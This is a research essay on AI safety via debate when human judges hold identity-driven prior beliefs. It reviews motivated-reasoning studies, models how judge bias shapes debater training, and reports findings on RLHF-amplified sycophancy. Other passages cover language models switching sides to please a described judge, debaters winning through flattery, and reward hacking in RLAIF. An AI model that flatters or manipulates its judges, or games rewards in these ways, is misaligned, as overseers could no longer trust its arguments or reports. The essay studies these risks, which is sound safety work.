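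Edwards and Smith made all their arguments moderately strong, so they could not compare the effect of prior belief with that of argument quality. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann made that comparison in a 2026 article in *Cognition* and found that people's ratings of everyday arguments depended more on whether they already believed the conclusion than on how good the argument was. If debate judges behave the same way, a debater will gain more from defending what the judge already believes than from arguing well.

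### Choosing a principle to suit the people involved

A judge can also accept or reject a moral principle depending on whom it would help. In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues tested this with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Its usual rival, deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results.

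Researchers asked 88 students in California whether it was justified to throw a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half the students read that the man was called Tyrone Payton and that the people in the bus were members of the New York Philharmonic. The others read that he was called Chip Ellsworth III and that his death would save the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected the students to assume that Tyrone was black and Chip was white. The students also rated general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Liberals were more willing to endorse the sacrifice and the principle behind it when the victim was Chip. More conservative students gave similar answers for both men. The pattern was the same in a second study of 176 people, which used a scenario about an overloaded lifeboat and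 changed only the victim's name.

The liberals did not seem to be acting on a considered belief that race should count. In a separate survey of 238 students, 87% said that a victim's race was irrelevant to whether harming him for a greater good was justified, and liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ. The researchers also asked some of the lifeboat participants whether they would have answered differently if the victim had been another race, and 92% said no.

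Another 38 students read both versions of the trolley story and gave almost identical answers to each (*r* = 0.98). Liberals who read about Tyrone first rejected his sacrifice and then Chip's as well. Those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept his sacrifice, and then Tyrone's. They wanted to be consistent, but the first story influenced which principle they applied to both. A debate judge who applies the same principle to a hundred debates may therefore have chosen it to suit the people in the first one. The evidence for this order effect is weak, because the analysis appears to have treated each student's two nearly identical answers as coming from different people.

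Conservatives showed the bias in a study of 144 students early in the Iraq war. They were more willing to accept civilian deaths to achieve a military goal when American forces killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American civilians. Liberals made no reliable distinction. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in the lifeboat study because it changed the attackers and their cause as well as the victims. A conservative who believed that only the American side was fighting a just war had a principled reason to judge the two attacks differently.

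Uhlmann and colleagues then tried to create the preference. They had 92 students unscramble sentences containing words about either patriotism or multiculturalism. Those who saw the patriotic words were more accepting of Iraqi civilian deaths, averaging 4.17 against 3.59 on a seven-point scale. The words made no reliable difference when the victims were American. Many experiments using this kind of subtle prompting have since failed to replicate, so this study adds little. In four of the five studies, the key result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is a reason to be cautious about all five. The lifeboat study is still the closest of these experiments to the moral swap test that a developer would need, because only the victim's name differed between its two versions.

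### Who wins debates in front of real voters

Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied people who had chosen to judge debates. They collected 67,315 debates and almost 200,000 votes from debate.org, a website where two users argued in writing and other users voted. Voters awarded points for conduct, spelling, sources and, above all, convincing arguments. Many voters also stated their politics and religion on their profiles.

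Researchers tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points to in political debates between a liberal and a conservative. Always guessing the side that won more often was right 50.9% of the time. Predictions based on the best set of language features, such as rhetorical questions and polite phrases, were right 59.6% of the time. Guessing that voters would favour the debater who shared their ideology was right 80.4% of the time, and adding the language features raised this only to 81.8%.

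Counting rhetorical questions is a poor way to measure the quality of an argument, but even a perfect measure would have predicted these votes less well than the voters' ideology did. Voters on the same debate often disagreed, so a method that used only the text, and therefore named the same winner for every voter, could have been right at most 75.4% of the time.

Religion mattered much less to voters who changed their minds. Durmus and Cardie studied debates on religious topics between people of different religious ideologies, such as an atheist and a Christian. They looked at voters who shared one debater's ideology and had changed their position after reading the debate. Predicting that the debater with the same ideology had convinced the voter was correct 65.4% of the time, and predictions based on language alone were equally accurate. A text-based method could have been right up to 92.9%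 of the time, so the quality of the arguments could still have had a large effect.

The two results come from different topics and different kinds of vote, so the gap between 80% and 65% does not measure how much less biased the persuadable voters were. The voters chose which debates to read and could see the debaters' profiles. A liberal voter who gave a liberal debater more points may have been loyal to the group or have already agreed with the argument.

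### When arguments change minds

People seem to rarely reverse their moral decisions. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. Few people switched, even after reading only reasons for the other option. The version with reasons for both options is most like a debate, although nobody replied to anybody else.

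*Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In the experiments it reports, people with opposing views received the same information about political issues, and both groups usually moved slightly toward the position the information supported, by similar amounts. Coppock found little sign of a backlash, in which people become more certain of their original view after reading evidence against it. In 2020, he and Andrew Guess had also repeated the 1979 death penalty experiment in a modern form, with a comparison group, and found no general tendency for the two sides to move apart.

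These findings are compatible, because an argument can change a person's confidence without changing their vote. Suppose an argument has a weight of 1.5 for both the rancher and the vegan. The rancher's odds that eating meat is wrong go from 1:4 to 1.5:4, or from 20% to 27%. The vegan's go from 4:1 to 6:1, or from 80% to 86%. Both have moved towards Alice by the same factor, but both will still vote as they would have before the debate.

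Coppock's results also limit what one can conclude from low ratings. Edwards and Smith asked people how strong an argument was, not how far it had changed their minds. A rancher may call Alice's argument weak and still become slightly less sure of his own view. The developer will get the biased ratings if she asks judges which debater argued better, but she may find that they changed their minds more than those ratings suggest if she asks before and after the debate how likely they think the conclusion is. However, Coppock mostly studied information about public policy, and people may resist an argument about a basic moral premise more than they resist a statistic.

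A developer who measures judges before and after they read arguments also needs a comparison group that reads nothing in between. Rehren (2020) compared people's answers to moral dilemmas and two moral questionnaires over time, and found that reasons could not easily explain the changes in their judgements. Without a comparison group, the developer might mistake such changes for persuasion.

Time to think may make good arguments more effective. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene had people read about an adult brother and sister who secretly have sex once, by mutual consent and with contraception. Some then read a strong argument that the act was acceptable because disgust at incest evolved in response to the risk of unhealthy children, which contraception had removed in this case. Others read a weak argument that the act would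 increase the amount of love in the world. People who had to answer immediately were about equally critical after either argument, but those who had to wait two minutes were more accepting after the strong one.

This is encouraging for debate, since the judges can have as much time as they need. But few people belong to a group that defines itself by its view of incest, so the experiment does not show that two minutes would help the rancher. Another experiment in the same paper found that among people who had first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers, those who did better on the puzzles gave more consequentialist answers to moral dilemmas (*r* = 0.39). *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, a self-published report, found only *r* = 0.08 among more than 300 people who solved the puzzles first, though it adds that Paxton's team obtained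 *r* = 0.44 with a different dilemma in 2014. A second report with the same title gives *r* = 0.14 for another attempt. The correlation was not statistically significant in either replication attempt.

Reflection may not always push people in the same direction. In experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, reported by the psychology news site PsyPost, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against killing. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about. Judges with more time may weigh arguments better, but a developer cannot assume that they will also agree with each other more.

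A single counterexample can weaken people's belief in a moral principle. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) studied people who strongly endorsed the principle that one should do whatever saves the most lives. The researchers presented a case in which almost everybody thinks this would be wrong, such as a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use his organs to save five patients. People endorsed the principle less strongly afterwards because they could not accept what it implied, and the change was still there hours later.

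### Rejecting a premise because of its conclusion

Few people would accuse Horne's participants of bias. They reasoned backwards, from a conclusion they were sure was false to a premise that must be at fault, and logic permits this. If two premises together guarantee a conclusion, the conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises are jointly:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(premise 1 and premise 2)

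Alice might argue that it is wrong to cause an animal serious harm merely for pleasure, and that people who eat beef do that. Before noticing where this leads, the rancher thinks the first premise is 90% likely and the second 80%. If the two are independent, there is a 72% chance that both are true, so the conclusion that eating beef is wrong must be at least 72% likely. But he thinks it is only 10% likely. To be consistent, he has to change at least one of these estimates, though the argument doesn't determine which. He can raise the 10%, or he can lower his confidence in a premise, perhaps because he realises that people also eat beef for protein and that his town depends on selling it.

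John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to choose between a moral judgement and a principle that conflicts with it, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with firm judgements about particular cases, such as that slavery is wrong, and looks for general principles that explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, the person revises one or the other, and continues until the judgements and principles fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. On this view, a firm moral judgement is a kind of evidence. If a rancher has thought hard about animals and remains sure that it is acceptable to slaughter a well-kept steer, his certainty can count against a premise that implies otherwise.

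Peter Singer objected to this in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), arguing that many moral intuitions may be left over from abandoned religions or from customs that once helped a group survive, and that a moral theory need not match them. If he is right, the rancher's certainty carries little weight and Alice's argument has to be answered on its merits. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that teaching can make people rely less on intuition, which Singer would welcome. For someone who follows Rawls, this could also mean ignoring evidence. A developer who tells judges to set their intuitions aside has taken Singer's side, perhaps without realising it.

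Extra scrutiny for unwelcome arguments can be justified as well. Edwards and Smith compare it to a choice under uncertainty. Checking an argument takes effort, so it is worth doing only if a mistake is likely enough:

chance of a mistake × cost of being misled > cost of checking

If being misled is five times as bad as the effort of checking, checking is worthwhile only when the rancher thinks the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If he puts that chance at 10% for Bob's argument and 60% for Alice's, he is right to check only Alice's. Scientists do much the same when they recheck their equipment after a surprising result but not after an expected one.

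This defence covers the decision to check, but not everything people do afterwards. If both arguments contain a mistake, the rancher will find only the one in Alice's, and he should remember that he never looked for one in the other argument. A debate helps because Alice has a strong reason to point out the mistake he missed. Edwards and Smith add that the defence assumes people formed their original beliefs rationally, and they doubt this is always true of opinions on abortion or gay rights. They also say it does not excuse the students who counted one objection several times.

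### Using group cues to tell the difference

One judge may reject Alice's premise after careful thought, while another rejects it to protect his standing among his neighbours. The developer can help distinguish them by changing only which group the conclusion favours. The first judge is responding to the moral features of the case, so his verdict should stay the same, while the second judge's verdict should change with the group. The swap test can therefore help with moral premises as well as disputed facts.

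The test depends on what the judge thinks is morally relevant. In the survey by Uhlmann and colleagues, only 13% of students thought a victim's race or nationality should matter, but 54% thought his social distance from the person judging should. Many moral traditions also hold that people owe more to their families and neighbours than to strangers. A rancher who is more lenient towards other ranchers may be acting on that principle. If so, he should also accept vegans being more lenient towards other vegans, and a developer can ask him whether he does.

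The test can also miss a bias that has become a prior belief. If the rancher took his view of slaughter from his neighbours and has since moved to a city where nobody cares, he will pass. Rawls tried to exclude such judgements at an earlier stage by giving weight only to considered judgements, not those people make when they are hesitant, upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Applied strictly, this would disqualify anyone who earns a living from cattle, including most of the people who know cattle best.

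The hardest problem for the criterion is that belonging to a group often gives people relevant experience. A rancher who has seen thousands of calves settle within days of weaning may dismiss Alice's claim that they suffer for weeks. A disabled judge may reject an argument for assisted dying because it assumes that a life like hers is miserable. Their verdicts will differ from those of other groups, and a developer who treated the difference as bias would discard some of her best evidence.

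A researcher could try to separate experience from group membership by recruiting judges who have only one of them. A vet from the city may have handled cattle for twenty years without belonging to a ranching community, while a rancher's cousin who works in a bank may belong to one without ever having handled cattle. If only the vet agrees with the rancher, experience is the likelier explanation, and if only the cousin does, identity is. The comparison is still imperfect, because the vet may have her own reasons to believe that the animals she treats are content, and the cousin may have learned a good deal about cattle from his family.

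It also helps if judges explain what they know, because the debaters can then respond to it. But a judge who cannot give a reason is not necessarily biased. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when people stick to a moral judgement while admitting that they cannot defend it, as many do with the story of the brother and sister. Some have taken this as proof that feelings, not reasons, produce moral judgements. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, argue that reasons can explain it. A person might, for example, doubt the story's claim that nobody was hurt, or think that the siblings should not have taken the risk. The rancher may likewise be right about his animals long before he can say how he knows.

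## What debaters are rewarded for when verdicts follow identity

The ranchers' verdicts make the debaters more likely to argue as Bob did, whatever the ranchers' reasons for picking him. How much this favours conclusions that flatter the judge depends on how strong the bias is and how the developer uses the verdict.

### A simple model of who wins

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. Suppose a debater's chance of winning is

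P(win) = σ(*q* + *b*·*s*)

Here σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The variable *q* is the debater's advantage in argument quality, which is negative if the opponent argues better, and *b* is the strength of the judge's identity bias. The term *s* is +1 if the debater defends a welcome conclusion and −1 if it is unwelcome.

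Suppose Alice argues against eating meat and has the better argument, with *q* = 1. An unbiased judge would pick her σ(1) = 73% of the time. A rancher with *b* = 2 would pick her only σ(1 − 2) = 27% of the time, so Bob would win 73% of the time with a worse argument. A vegan judge with an equally strong bias in her favor would pick her σ(1 + 2) = 95% of the time. Whenever *b* is greater than *q*, a debater with the better argument will lose more often than win if the judge dislikes the conclusion.

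A bias of 2 is large, and the protest experiment gives a rough idea of a more realistic value. Among hierarchical communitarians, the odds of saying that the protesters blocked pedestrians were about 4.5 times as high for the recruitment centre (74:26) as for the abortion clinic (39:61). In the model, going from an unwelcome to a welcome conclusion multiplies the odds by e²ᵇ, so *b* was about 0.75. The average correlation of 0.245 from Ditto and colleagues converts to a *b* of just under 0.5.

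| Bias *b* | Better argument (*q* = 1), unwelcome conclusion | Better argument (*q* = 1), welcome conclusion | Equal arguments, welcome conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 85% | 68% |
| 2 | 27% | 95% | 88% |

With a bias of ordinary size, a clearly better argument still usually wins. But the two debaters are often equally skilled copies of one model, so *q* will be close to zero on many questions. A *b* of 0.5 then gives the welcome side 62% of the verdicts, and training repeats that advantage over thousands of debates.

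On a moral question, nobody can measure *q* and *b* separately. A rancher's considered rejection of Alice's premise would raise *b*, and so would fear of his neighbours. The debaters would learn the same thing from either.

### If the developer assigns sides at random

Suppose a coin toss decides which answer each debater defends, and training rewards the winner. Each debater gets the side the ranchers prefer half the time, so in the long run two equally good debaters each win half their debates, however biased the ranchers are.

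Biased verdicts give debaters a weaker learning signal. With *b* = 2, a debater who argues better by *q* = 1 wins 95% of the time on the welcome side and 27% on the unwelcome side. That averages 61%, compared with 73% before an unbiased judge. For small improvements, the slope of σ gives the extra chance of winning per unit of extra quality. With equal arguments and no bias, the slope is 0.25, so raising *q* by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. With *b* = 2, the slope is about 0.105 and the same improvement adds only about one point, because the judge's bias nearly settles most verdicts before the debate starts.

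To detect the improvement as reliably as before, the developer would need (0.25 ÷ 0.105)², or about 5.7, times as many debates. If she knows which side each judge is inclined to favor and adjusts the scoring for it, she would need about 2.4 times as many. When *b* is 0.5, the slope is still 0.235, so the loss hardly matters.

Assigning sides at random cancels the judge's bias only if the debaters cannot change it. Bob might tell the rancher that people who have never pulled a calf want to run his life, which makes Bob's conclusion more welcome without adding anything to his argument. When Alice has the unwelcome side, she might begin by praising how well ranchers care for their animals, so that agreeing with her feels less like a betrayal. Since *b*·*s* and *q* are added inside the same function, a point gained from the judge's loyalties raises the chance of winning exactly as much as a point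 gained from argument. Training will reinforce whichever is easier to produce, on both sides.

Human judges respond to more than the substance of a case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that changing how one side presented its case moved the verdicts of 369 people towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not the side was right.

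### If debaters choose their side

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues first proposed, the debaters pick their own answers. Suppose again that the case against eating meat is better by *q* = 1 and the rancher's bias is 2. A debater who argues against eating meat wins 27% of the time against an opponent who defends it. The debater would win 73% of the time by switching to the answer the rancher favours. Training therefore pushes debaters towards the judge's favoured answer whenever the bias outweighs the difference in quality.

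Both debaters are under the same pressure, so both may end up defending the answer that ranchers like. The bias then helps neither, and each wins half the time. A debater that switched back to the unwelcome answer would win only 27% of the time, so neither has a reason to switch, and the rancher never hears the better case. Where *q* is greater than *b*, both debaters settle on the unwelcome answer instead. At a realistic level of bias, debaters therefore drift toward the welcome answer only on questions where the two cases are fairly close. Moral questions that people still argue about are likely to include many of these.

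The direction of the drift also depends on what the debaters know about the judge. If they know that he is a rancher, they can defend eating meat to him and condemn it to a vegan judge. If they know only that 60% of the judge pool are ranchers and the rest vegans, all with a bias of 2, the ranchers' answer wins 58% of the time when the arguments are equally strong, and the debaters drift towards the majority. A panel drawn from several groups would change that calculation.

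In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models choose sides in this way. They collected 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer after a rewording. They then told each model to convince a judge, described one who would probably disagree with the model's earlier answer, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, one model had put duty above retribution, so its judge was vindictive and favored vigilante justice.

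All four models rarely abandoned their earlier answer without a description of the judge, but did so much more often with one (*p* < 0.0001). The researchers had not trained the models on any verdicts, so a debate reward could not have created this tendency. Facing an opponent did not reliably reduce switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where a single adviser argues unopposed, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

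The experiment does not show that switching helps debaters win. The judge that ruled was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had instructions to be objective and did not play the person in the description. With this judge, debaters won more often when they defended their initial answers. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Other results from Carro and colleagues make that reading doubtful. A different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against a debater's original answer as clearer and more relevant, so argument quality does not obviously explain the wins. The judge also chose the same answer to a question in 78% to 86% of repeated rulings, even though the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the debaters won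 with their original answers because the judge already shared them, the result is an example of the bias in the model above. However, some of the questions were easy, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe, and any judge would repeatedly choose the good answer to those.

### If the verdict becomes the training label

A developer can also treat the winning answer as correct and train a model to give it. Assigning sides at random can make the debaters' rewards fair, but it doesn't remove the bias from these answers, because judges favor a welcome conclusion whoever argues for it. Suppose ranchers judge 1,000 debates in which the case against eating meat is better by *q* = 1 and *b* is 2. They will label eating meat as fine in about 731 of them. Collecting more debates would make the 73% more precise, but no closer to what an unbiased judge would have said. A model that always gives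 the most likely label would defend eating meat every time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a bias passes through the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In this method people compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the main model towards responses with a high predicted reward. The reward model usually assumes that

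P(*y* beats *y*′) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))

where *r* is the reward for each response. This has the same form as the model of who wins a debate. Fitted to the ranchers' verdicts, it gives the welcome answer a reward that is higher by *b* − *q*, or 1. The reward model has made no mistake about the ranchers. It predicts their choices correctly, and their bias is one of the things it has to predict.

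In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training then changes the odds of each answer:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The number β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose the model initially defends eating meat 30% of the time. With a reward gap of 1 in favour of that answer, the share rises to 54% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 3. With unbiased judges, the gap would have been 1 in the other direction, and the share would have fallen to 14% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 3. Models that start out nearly certain change much less. For example, a model that defended meat 0.1% of the time would do so only 0.3% of the time at β = 1.

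Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the example, a penalty of 1 would keep the share at 30%, whereas unbiased verdicts would have lowered it to 14%. The method also requires a list of false beliefs. No such list exists for the question of whether it is wrong to eat meat, and a developer who penalised the conclusions that ranchers like would be deciding that question herself.

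### What people's ratings have taught models so far

Ordinary human feedback provides some evidence on whether raters reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset Anthropic had used to train its assistants. A person had chosen the better response in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and used these features to predict the person's choice.

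Whether a response matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points (*b* of at most 0.24). The raters also rewarded truthfulness. Training against a reward model built partly on such choices increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others.

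More recent work suggests that agreeing with the user still scores higher on a large minority of questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers drew more responses and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest, as their analysis predicts.

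Biased ratings do not always affect the finished model much. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, when the models had only been taught to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training increased it in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The preference data did favor sycophancy, since an internal measure of it was higher for the chosen responses than for the rejected ones. Some of the example conversations came from larger models that had been through preference training, so human raters' bias may have entered through those conversations.

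Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Before post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference training), the models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version afterwards showed this behavior. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that even untuned models often gave up correct answers under pressure. It is unclear from these studies how much human choices contribute, so a developer cannot assume that removing bias from her verdicts would give her debaters with no inclination to flatter.

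Preference data are also indirect evidence about group identity. Shapira and colleagues point out that a rater may prefer an agreeable response because it seems kinder to the user or because the rater shares the user's belief. They expect the effect of shared belief to be strongest when the person who writes a question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this. A debate judge has no user to be kind to, so only shared belief is relevant to the rancher.

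A sycophantic model adapts its answers to each user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they received. A model trained on labels from a pool of ranchers would instead give the ranchers' answer to everyone, including vegans. A developer who tested only for sycophancy might miss this, because the model would readily contradict vegan users.

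### When an opponent can expose flattery

In a debate, Alice has a strong reason to warn the rancher about Bob's flattery, whereas nobody warns the rater in ordinary feedback. If Bob says that only city people object to beef, she can quote the remark and point out that it is not evidence about cattle. If this reduced the rancher's bias from 2 to 0.5, her chance of winning would rise from 27% to 62%. She has to get the bias below 1 to win more often than not.

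Some evidence suggests that a good explanation can beat a pleasant falsehood. Sharma and colleagues also wrote persuasive responses that agreed with a user's misconception and compared them with two kinds of correction. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the agreeable response to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually won, although on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still won 45% of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Having an opponent seems to help during training as well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that an opposing critic kept a weaker AI judge reliable for longer while they trained a model on maths problems, although critics could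 learn to exploit the judge too.

All these questions had right answers, and the judges had no group interest in them. In the rancher's case, Alice's warning can work only if Bob has said something she can quote. If Bob talks only about protein and pasture, she has nothing to quote, but the rancher may still favour him because of what accepting Alice's view would mean at home.

Training may make this more common. Suppose Bob has ten ways to defend meat, all equally common at first, against the same case from Alice. Nine of them win 55% of the time. The tenth is blatant flattery, which Alice exposes, and it wins 1% of the time. On average, the ten win less often than Alice's case. Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues, very light training makes the defence of meat slightly rarer. Training at β = 1 makes it slightly more common, because the debater stops using the flattery and keeps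 the other nine defences. Exposing the flattery therefore doesn't change which conclusion wins.

The rancher must also agree that the influence is improper. In the lifeboat study by Uhlmann and colleagues, nearly everyone said that a victim's race had not affected their answer, and someone who believes that might correct himself if a debater showed him otherwise. But a rancher who believes he owes his neighbours loyalty will not regard Alice's observation as an objection. Her warning could even backfire. Kahan attributes the bias to a threat to the judge's standing in his group, and "you are voting with your neighbours" is a threat of that kind. Bob could reply that Alice has insulted every rancher in the county, and the same bias would then affect the rancher's decision about whose accusation was fair.

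Finally, if the debaters choose their own answers and both pick the one ranchers like, neither gains by telling a rancher judge that he likes it too much. Assigning opposite sides at random guarantees that someone argues against that answer, which is a stronger reason to do it than cancelling the bias. None of these experiments tested what happens when a debater arguing the other side tells a human judge that his group is influencing him. The nearest evidence comes from debates over disputed facts, where researchers could measure how accurate judges with strong prior beliefs became.

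## Experiments on AI debate with judges who already hold a view

A rancher who judges a debate about meat already has an opinion. Most judges in the early debate experiments had none, because researchers asked them about a long text that only the debaters could read. In one of these studies (Khan and colleagues, 2024), non-expert human judges were right up to 88% of the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) objected in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that this work left out judges with strong prior beliefs, and ran an experiment that included them.

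### Debates about COVID-19

They surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds of argument from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could ask it questions. In debate, one copy of the model argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. The models could cite web pages, including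 misleading ones. After the three rounds, the judge answered again.

These are the shares of right answers, from 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |

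Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a difference that Rahman and colleagues' abstract describes as an improvement in accuracy. These judges' accuracy rose 6.9 points with debate and fell 7.5 points with consultancy, and it started 0.8 points higher in the debate sessions. About half of the difference therefore comes from consultancy making judges less accurate.

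The sceptics' 4.7 points are also debate's lead over consultancy, and 2.7 of those points existed before anyone had argued. Rahman and colleagues report this lead as non-significant in their text (*p* = 0.2) but give *p* < 0.01 in a figure caption. A simple comparison of the two final percentages gives a *p* of about 0.3, which is much closer to the value in the text. However, this comparison treats every session as independent, although each judge completed several. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for the repeated sessions, they found only weak evidence that debate's advantage differed between the two groups (*p* = 0.13).

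Debate's clearest benefit was that judges seldom gave up a right answer. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, where a single adviser argued unopposed. When they began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of their final answers were still right. For sceptics the figure was 60.9%, and their pattern of changes did not differ reliably between debate and consultancy.

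If the rancher is wrong about methane, debate has to correct a firmly held mistake, which is harder. Among judges who began wrong and were at least 70% confident, debate corrected 33.3% of the answers and consultancy corrected 41.9%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but these results show no sign that debate is better at changing such judges' minds.

Judges' confidence also became more accurate after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which judges listen to a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have scored better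 by always saying 50%. Judges in both conditions were still overconfident, especially when more than 80% sure.

All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore come from better judges with more practice. The 7-point gain within debate is more reliable because it compares the same people before and after, but it was still measured in a selected group.

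The sceptics also began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, even though the two groups disagreed about the pandemic as a whole. This is unsurprising, because the true answer didn't always conflict with a sceptic's views. Neither group had a reason to resist the true claim that flight has helped bats evolve defences against viruses, and a sceptic might be pleased to hear that cloth masks work poorly. A rise in overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that debate overcame what a group wanted to believe. A better test would look only at claims where the true answer was unwelcome to the judge's group.

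### Debates about unfamiliar science

A later experiment tied each claim to a broader belief that could mislead the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then asked a more specific one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded some research and gave up. Someone who thinks that such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is false.

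The researchers balanced the debate group so that about half, 45 of 92 people, held the false general belief. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each made three statements of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could carry over what they learned from another.

Before the debate, 38 of the 92 judges (41.3%) chose the right specific answer. Afterwards, 53 did (57.6%, *p* = 0.028). Nineteen judges switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Most of the improvement came from judges with the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Accuracy among those with the true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither group's change was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

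Part of the rise in the first group might come from confusion rather than learning. If a debate only left people guessing, a group that began at 20% would move up towards 50%. But guessing would also have moved the other group down from 62% towards 50%, and that group went up, so confusion cannot explain the whole result.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how strongly the starting belief pulled on the verdict. Suppose, as in the earlier model of who wins a debate, that the debater defending the truth wins with probability σ(*q* + *b*) before a judge whose general belief is true, and σ(*q* − *b*) before a judge whose belief is false. Here *q* is the advantage of having the truth on one's side and *b* is the pull of the belief. Then

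*q* + *b* = 0.86, which gives 70.2%

*q* − *b* = −0.22, which gives 44.4%

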